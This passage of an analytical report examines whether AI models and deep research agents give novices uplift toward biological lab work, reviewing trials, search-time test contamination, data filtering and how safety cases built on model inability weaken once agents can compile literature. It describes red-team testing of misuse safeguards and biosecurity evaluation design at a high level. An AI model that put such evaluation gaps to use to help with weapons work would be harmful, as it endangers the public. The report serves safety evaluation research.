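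People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) This is less decisive than it sounds, because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three, so an early lead shows up again in the later counts.

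Differences between people seem to have mattered a lot. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least five did in the internet group and four in the AI group. A few capable people probably succeeded at most tasks with or without AI. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning also predicted who managed to grow cells, but how much a person used AI did not.

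The trial left out much of what a real project would involve. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through all the steps. They also couldn't study outside the sessions, though a determined person would. These limits applied to both groups, so it is hard to tell whether they made the benefit of AI look larger or smaller.

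### A small trial that encouraged deep research

One laboratory study asked people to use deep research. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The recruits had to put a supplied gene into bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took three days, and each person could try twice.

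Five people had only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT with o1, and the researchers encouraged them to turn on deep research. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so its reports probably came from that model, even though the model named in the study is o1.

On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without had done so. A chemical test then confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. With groups this small, even the gap on the first attempt is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had made no difference, the ChatGPT group would still have led by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance.

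The researchers also helped people who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This was reasonable in a pilot study meant to find out how to run such trials, but it probably made the groups' results more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with some uplift.

Their observations may be more useful than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button that their machines didn't have. Switching to written answers with deep research seemed to solve this. But participants complained that the answers were too detailed and slowed the work down, so an agent that saves someone a long search can still give them a lot to read in the middle of an experiment.

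The Los Alamos task was too easy to separate the groups clearly, because most people could eventually do it with the internet and some help. The core sequence in Cambridge was too hard, because hardly anyone could do it. A trial measures uplift best when the task's difficulty is somewhere between these, but designers can't easily predict where. Experts and skilled forecasters who had not seen the Cambridge results overestimated both groups, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the sequence.

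### Why the gains on paper did not reach the laboratory

The Cambridge trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but it should have detected one as large as Zhang, Knight and colleagues found, so its size probably doesn't explain the conflict. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, and about 17 people with AI would have succeeded instead of four. The trial's results rule out a rate that high with reasonable confidence. Written tests and laboratory work therefore seem to differ in how much AI helps, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

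Some of the evidence suggests that tacit knowledge explains the difference. Most people in both groups failed at the harder tasks, even with every relevant website available. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show things that are hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample clean or what healthy cells look like.

The results for the separate tasks fit this explanation less well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the signs of a benefit from AI were clearest on this task. AI did not help people finish assembling DNA, although much of that task involves comparing sequences and choosing the right materials. A language model ought to help most with those parts, because they depend more on information than on manual skill.

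The models' mistakes probably explain part of this. Hong and colleagues reviewed participants' questions and the models' answers, and found that people successfully got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but correct requests came at about the same rate in both groups.

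In a 2026 study, *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts from the trial. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises the study and reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues saw, but both analyses used the same conversations, so they don't count as separate experiments.

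Frequent mistakes in the AI's advice don't prove that the advice caused the failures, because a person might ignore bad advice or recover from it the next day. It would help to compare failure rates between people who received good and bad advice at the same step. The internet group also did just as badly without any advice from a model. Wrong advice can therefore explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group, but not why 94% of all participants never completed the sequence. They may have lacked practice, time or basic knowledge of biology.

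Lack of knowledge and wrong advice also make each other worse, because a beginner who doesn't notice that a suggested material is wrong may lose several days. This would help explain why AI does well on written questions but helps novices less in a laboratory. Someone can get a multiple-choice question right by copying a model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to turn the answer into a series of actions, notice when something looks wrong, and know what to ask next.

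Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group in Cambridge never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. People who used AI more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, but those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could hide a benefit. Better training might have increased the benefit, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people got much worse results with the models than the models could get alone.

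If wrong advice was the main problem, novices with a more accurate model should do noticeably better in the same laboratory. If they mostly lacked manual skill, a better model should make little difference unless it can also watch them work and correct them. A deep research agent might reduce wrong advice by checking sources before answering, but only where the right answer is published and the agent chooses the right source.

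### What newer trials could settle

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed. The Cambridge trial therefore remains the best evidence about practical work, although its participants used models more than a year old. Models have since become far better at finding obscure facts and score higher on written biology tests.

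Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with additional tools built around a model. A deep research agent is one of those tools, so their trial is only indirect evidence of how novices would do with a good agent, even one from 2025.

Repeating the trial would be expensive but feasible. One of its co-authors, writing for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and recommends running one like it every six months. On that schedule, two more would have finished by August 2026. Finding people who can organise a trial is apparently harder than finding the money, since this one took a team of four more than a year. AI companies also release models much faster than anyone can run an eight-week experiment, and four new frontier models came out during this one.

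Repeating the trial could change people's estimates of the risk. According to METR, the Cambridge result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the actual trial's results, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, so the results may explain only part of the change.

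Testing people who already have laboratory skills would be at least as useful. Outside assessors expected graduate students and researchers changing fields to benefit most, and Anthropic's planning trials found clear gains for experts, but no published laboratory trial seems to have compared such people with and without AI. They could do the manual work and recognise more of the bad advice, so any remaining benefit would come largely from faster reading and better planning. A trial could give one group a search engine, another an ordinary chatbot and a third a deep research agent, then set them a harmless problem whose solution is scattered across many papers. The difference between the chatbot and agent groups would directly measure the benefit of compiling the literature with less effort.

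## What happens to a safety argument that relied on the barrier?

The simplest argument that an AI model is safe to release is that it isn't capable enough to help anyone do serious harm. One version also assumes that people couldn't easily make up for what the model lacks, because the missing knowledge is scattered across papers that take training and months of work to compile. A deep research agent does much of that work, so the argument needs to be reassessed.

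### What an inability argument claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI. In its scheme, a developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

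They count a system as unable only if it would be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so developers use proxy tasks. These are safer exercises, such as answering questions about the related science, that a model should manage if it could help with the dangerous task. If the model fails the exercise even after extra training on it, the developer infers that it would fail at the dangerous task too.

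The inference holds only if the testers are about as resourceful as the people who might misuse the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues doubt that testers will find the best scaffolding, the software that organises a model's steps and gives it tools. They therefore want the model to fail much easier versions of the task too, as a margin of safety. They consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

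*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example for hacking. The developer claims that the system can't do something "even absent any safeguards". To support this, the developer has to show that the system can't bring someone without technical training up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The testers also need to know how well such people do with internet search alone, much as in the biology uplift studies.

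The people who developed these arguments didn't expect inability to be enough for long. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability but that later ones mostly won't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a control argument as well as an inability argument. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues start with a model that tests have already shown to give meaningful help, and write that in this case "we cannot make an inability safety case".

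### The version that depends on the literature

Here is the argument that research agents put under pressure:

1. The model fails the harmful task on its own.
2. Anyone who wanted to use it for that task would have to supply what it lacks.
3. Much of what it lacks is scattered across the technical literature, and few people have the time and training to compile it.
4. The model therefore adds little to what people could already do.

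Goemans and colleagues noted that developers often left such arguments implicit, so this one is a reconstruction. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) quotes Anthropic's early definition of ASL-2, which includes the comparison in the conclusion. A model stayed at ASL-2 if its information on weapons was too unreliable to be useful, or if it gave no information "that e.g. a search engine couldn't".

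Without tools, the model may fail as reliably as before, but a research agent can look for the missing material that the user once had to supply. Compiling the literature is still somewhat difficult, since agents miss papers behind paywalls and cite sources that don't support their claims. But a developer can no longer assume that the difficulty of compiling the literature will stop people, so the safety argument's conclusion may still be true but needs other support.

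*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes undercutting objections, which accept the evidence but deny that the conclusion follows from it, from rebutting objections, which offer evidence that the conclusion is false. A research agent undercuts a safety claim based on a test without web access. The test may have measured the model perfectly, but people now use an agent that can search the web. Rebutting the claim would require evidence that people do better at the dangerous work with the agent than with a search engine. The largest laboratory trial found no clear difference, though it tested a general set of AI tools from 2025.

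A test without web access was never enough to show inability in the strict sense, which requires the model to fail in every realistic setting. Goemans and colleagues include a web browser and agent software among the tools that the most thorough testers would add, but they suggest that less thorough testing may be enough when the concern is unsophisticated users. They worried about agents mainly because an attacker with technical skills could build one. That was reasonable in November 2024, but the following month Google released a research agent that users could select from a menu, so a novice can now get the agent software by choosing a mode.

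Test results obtained with search off don't describe a product that searches. This affects a lot of the published evidence, because developers can run automatically graded question sets with search on or off. According to Ho and Berg, such sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Safety cases are also supposed to cover a system's whole life, from early development to retirement, so adding a search tool to a model already on sale should reopen the case.

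### When looking up the answer is the ability

Turning search on creates a different problem, because the agent may find the answers to the test. OpenAI saw this with its hacking challenges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied it with medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* and distinguished three levels. In the mildest, the search results only point to websites that host the test. In the next, the agent retrieves the question's wording or the article behind it, but not the answer. In the most serious, it retrieves the question and the answer together.

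Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, an older question set based on medical exams. But the effect on scores can be small, because models already answer most of those questions correctly without help. Across six question sets, Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised the scores of Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch by at most about four percentage points.

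In Wang and colleagues' data, the same agent scored 28.5% without search and 40.6% with it on MedXpertQA, a harder set. They detected leaked answers for only 23 of its 2,450 questions, which could explain at most about one point of the 12-point gain. Their detector misses some leaks, but leaks could explain the rest only if it missed most of them. Search therefore seems to have helped mainly by finding medical information.

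OpenAI reported much smaller gains on its biology tests. One likely reason is that Tongyi DeepResearch runs on a model with 30 billion parameters, which probably contains less knowledge than OpenAI's did. If so, testing without search most understates what small open agents can do.

Whether a lookup counts as contamination depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose a question is about the fatigue strength of titanium after a particular heat treatment, and the agent finds the paper that reports it. This spoils the test if the aim is to see whether a model can work out the answer from metallurgy, but it is a success if the aim is to see whether an agent can find out what engineers know about titanium. Wang and colleagues want to measure reasoning, so they reasonably count finding a question's source article as contamination. When the danger lies in public knowledge, the developer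 needs to measure the agent's ability to find such sources.

In a safety argument, "capability" can mean either what a model can work out or what an agent can find out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that an argument can fail because a key term changes meaning partway through. A developer makes this mistake if it shows that a model can't work something out and then concludes that its users can't find it out.

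Real projects don't come with answer keys, so an agent that copies an answer from a website of exam questions has shown very little about its ability to review a literature. A good test of compilation would block the pages that contain the test but leave the scientific papers available. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, records of every search, and private or newly generated questions. For a compilation test, the isolated environment would need to include a large collection of papers, because otherwise it would prevent the agent from compiling the literature as well as from cheating.

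Contamination normally makes a model look better, but a high score on a safety test counts against release. A developer that excludes every attempt in which the model looked up the answer therefore makes its product appear safer. OpenAI guarded against this in its February 2025 hacking tests by reporting that the agent stayed below the High threshold even on its upper estimate, which counted the attempts that had found answers online.

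### A model that never learned the material

A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about dual-use biology, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects but no better than guessing on a demanding version of a hazardous-biology test.

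This approach is especially attractive for open-weight models. Their developers can't enforce controls after release, so they have to rely heavily on the argument that the model is unable to help with misuse, and never having trained it on the dangerous material seems like good support for that argument.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models an open-book exam. They had another language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They could still understand and use information that they were shown, so O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering needs other safeguards alongside it.

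The exam was much simpler than a literature review, because the researchers had already found the right abstract for each question and that abstract contained the whole answer. A model this small might be very bad at finding and reconciling hundreds of papers on printed titanium. But the result does rule out the comforting assumption that an agent can't use a paper on a subject its model never learned.

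The result could also be useful to companies that keep their weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult. This arrangement would protect only material that an ordinary user's agent couldn't find on the open web, unless the company also restricted the agent's searches.

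### How much faster would a whole project be?

Even a perfect research agent speeds up only the part of a project that consists of literature work. Let f be that part's share of the original time, and let s be the number of times faster the agent makes it. If the whole project took one unit of time, the literature work now takes f/s and everything else still takes 1 − f. The project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

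1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose that designing and testing the titanium bracket takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on the literature, and that the agent makes the literature work ten times faster. Those 30 days become three, the project takes 73 days, and the engineer finishes 1.37 times as fast. Even an agent that needed no time at all would leave her with 70 days of work. The results for other projects, still with s = 10, are:

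| Literature share of the project | Speed-up of the whole | Speed-up with instant literature work | Rework that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 9% of the original time |
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times | 27% |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 2 times | 45% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 72% |

The last column shows that a single error can cancel out the time the agent saves. If a wrong number in the report makes the engineer spend 27 days printing and testing a second set of brackets, she finishes on day 100, as she would have without the agent.

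Literature work was probably a large share of the Livermore physicists' project, but faster reading would have saved the staff at Stepnogorsk almost nothing.

The value of s should include the time needed to check the report. If the agent finishes in an hour but the engineer spends five days checking its sources, the 30 days shrink to about five, so s is about 6 and the whole project is only 1.33 times as fast. The agent saves fewer calendar days if she would have done some of the reading while waiting for test results. But it might also help with the other 70 days, for example by working out why a print failed.

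More importantly, the formula assumes the person would have finished the project anyway. Many people would never have begun, because they couldn't read the papers or didn't think the work was worth months of their time. The LessWrong post *a call for a quantitative report card for ai bioterrorism* suggests measuring capability by the resources a project would take, instead of treating it as something a person either has or lacks. If a project takes fewer resources, people who had no chance before may be able to attempt it.

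Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues offer a way to count them. They use a curve showing a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent, and a distribution of how much time novices are willing to spend. An AI system changes the curve. Here is an invented example with 1,000 hobbyists who want to print a titanium bicycle part that is safe to ride on:

| Time they would spend | People | Chance of success without the agent | Chance with it | Expected successes without | Expected successes with |
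|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 900 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 days | 90 | 2% | 10% | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 100 days | 10 | 30% | 45% | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The expected number of successes rises from 4.8 to 13.5, and more than 80% of the increase comes from the people willing to spend 50 days. Almost none of them would have succeeded without the agent, so comparing how long successful hobbyists took before and after it was available would miss most of the change. If nobody were willing to spend 50 days, the increase would be only 1.5. The numbers in such a table are very uncertain for weapons, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues would base theirs partly on surveys of experts.

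### "It is already on the internet"

A common objection is that an agent reading public documents can't tell anyone anything new. *Propaganda or Science*, a forum post about whether to ban open models over bioterrorism, states this as a "Principle of Substitution", under which anyone who wants a ban should have evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that a model with a search tool probably adds little, because a person could use the tool directly.

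This is right about information on the first page of search results, where an agent saves a few minutes. It is much weaker for scattered information, because the footnote assumes that a person gets as much out of a search tool as an agent does. On BrowseComp, the best agents now solve about three times as many questions as people did, although both had the public web. The word "easily" in the Principle of Substitution therefore matters a great deal, because agents have changed what is easy to find.

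The objection also conflicts with the inability argument it is supposed to support if a developer applies both to the same information. Both are reasons to think the model adds little, but the inability argument depends on the missing knowledge being hard to compile, and the objection depends on it being easy to get. Each can be true of different information, but neither covers information that is hard for a person to compile and easy for an agent.

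A stronger reply is that, although compiling the literature has become easier, a project also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge. *Propaganda or Science* has a second test, the "Blocker Principle", which is whether a lack of information is what actually stops people. The failures at Stepnogorsk and in the Cambridge trial give the sceptics a good deal of support on this point.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the hazardous-knowledge questions that both OpenAI and O'Brien's team used, responds to the point about materials and equipment. It argues that the shortage may not last, because laboratory work is becoming more automated and easier to outsource, but this is a forecast, and similar ones have failed before. It also argues that some knowledge helps people deal with the shortage itself. This seems more important, because it means that making the literature less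 work to read could also reduce some of the other obstacles. The paper adds that knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. This is plausible, but the size of the increase is unclear.

Even if a lack of materials and tacit knowledge stops nearly everyone, that doesn't support an inability argument about the model, because the user can't finish the project for reasons unrelated to the model. The safety claim would then depend on whether suppliers check their customers and on how hard it is to learn laboratory work alone, and an AI developer controls neither.

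### What a developer can still claim

A developer can still argue that its product gives people too little help to be dangerous, as long as the developer tests a person and the agent together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, whose staff supplied expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper defines uplift partly as a reduction in the time and skill a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan", which is very close to a reduction in compilation cost.

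The participants had little training. Most had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it. One group wrote a plan with a search engine, and another wrote one with the model. A third group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. This design separates help with starting a plan from help with improving one. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time.

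The experts sometimes judged the instructions in model-assisted plans to be as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material advantage over the search engine in only the radiological domain, one of four tested. A model can therefore give excellent instructions without helping people much more than a search engine would. A developer also can't assume that a reassuring result in one domain applies to another. These results concern written plans and come from Amazon's testing of its own model before release.

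A research agent needs to be tested with at least the search tools that the product has. The developer can add a margin of safety by giving the test version a better search engine and a larger budget than customers get. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company under commercial pressure might choose tasks its system does badly on, so outsiders should review the choice.

If the agent does give people a dangerous amount of help, the developer has to base its safety argument on safeguards instead. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues would have a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, record how long this takes, and add the delay that account bans would cause. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the answers would save, a novice saves no time by trying. In the bracket example the agent saved 27 days, so safeguards that took a month to get past would cancel that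 saving.

The developer would then keep testing after release and estimate the risk a month ahead, so it has time to fix any weakness. For a research agent, the red team's requests should include long series of questions that each look harmless. The argument also covers only one product. If an equally good agent is free to download without safeguards, people who want to cause harm can use that one.

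Physical controls don't depend on which agent a person uses. In February 2025, OpenAI encouraged people to prepare for a world in which informational barriers are "drastically lower", for example by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to biological threats. In the speed-up formula, such controls lengthen the part of a project that the agent doesn't shorten. If the agent cut the reading in a 100-day project from 30 days to 3, but customer checks added 40 days, the project would take 113 days, 13 more than it took originally.

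RAND's plan from August 2026 combines nine measures because its researchers think no single one is enough. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, and another expands the screening of products and customers. Three more are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the people responsible and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring how people use AI and sharing warning signs. According to RAND, losing access to materials and information may stop a lone person with few resources, while a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. Some of the measures will take years to build and test, and several will work poorly if the United States adopts them alone. A developer that cites physical controls in a safety case today can therefore count only on those that already exist.
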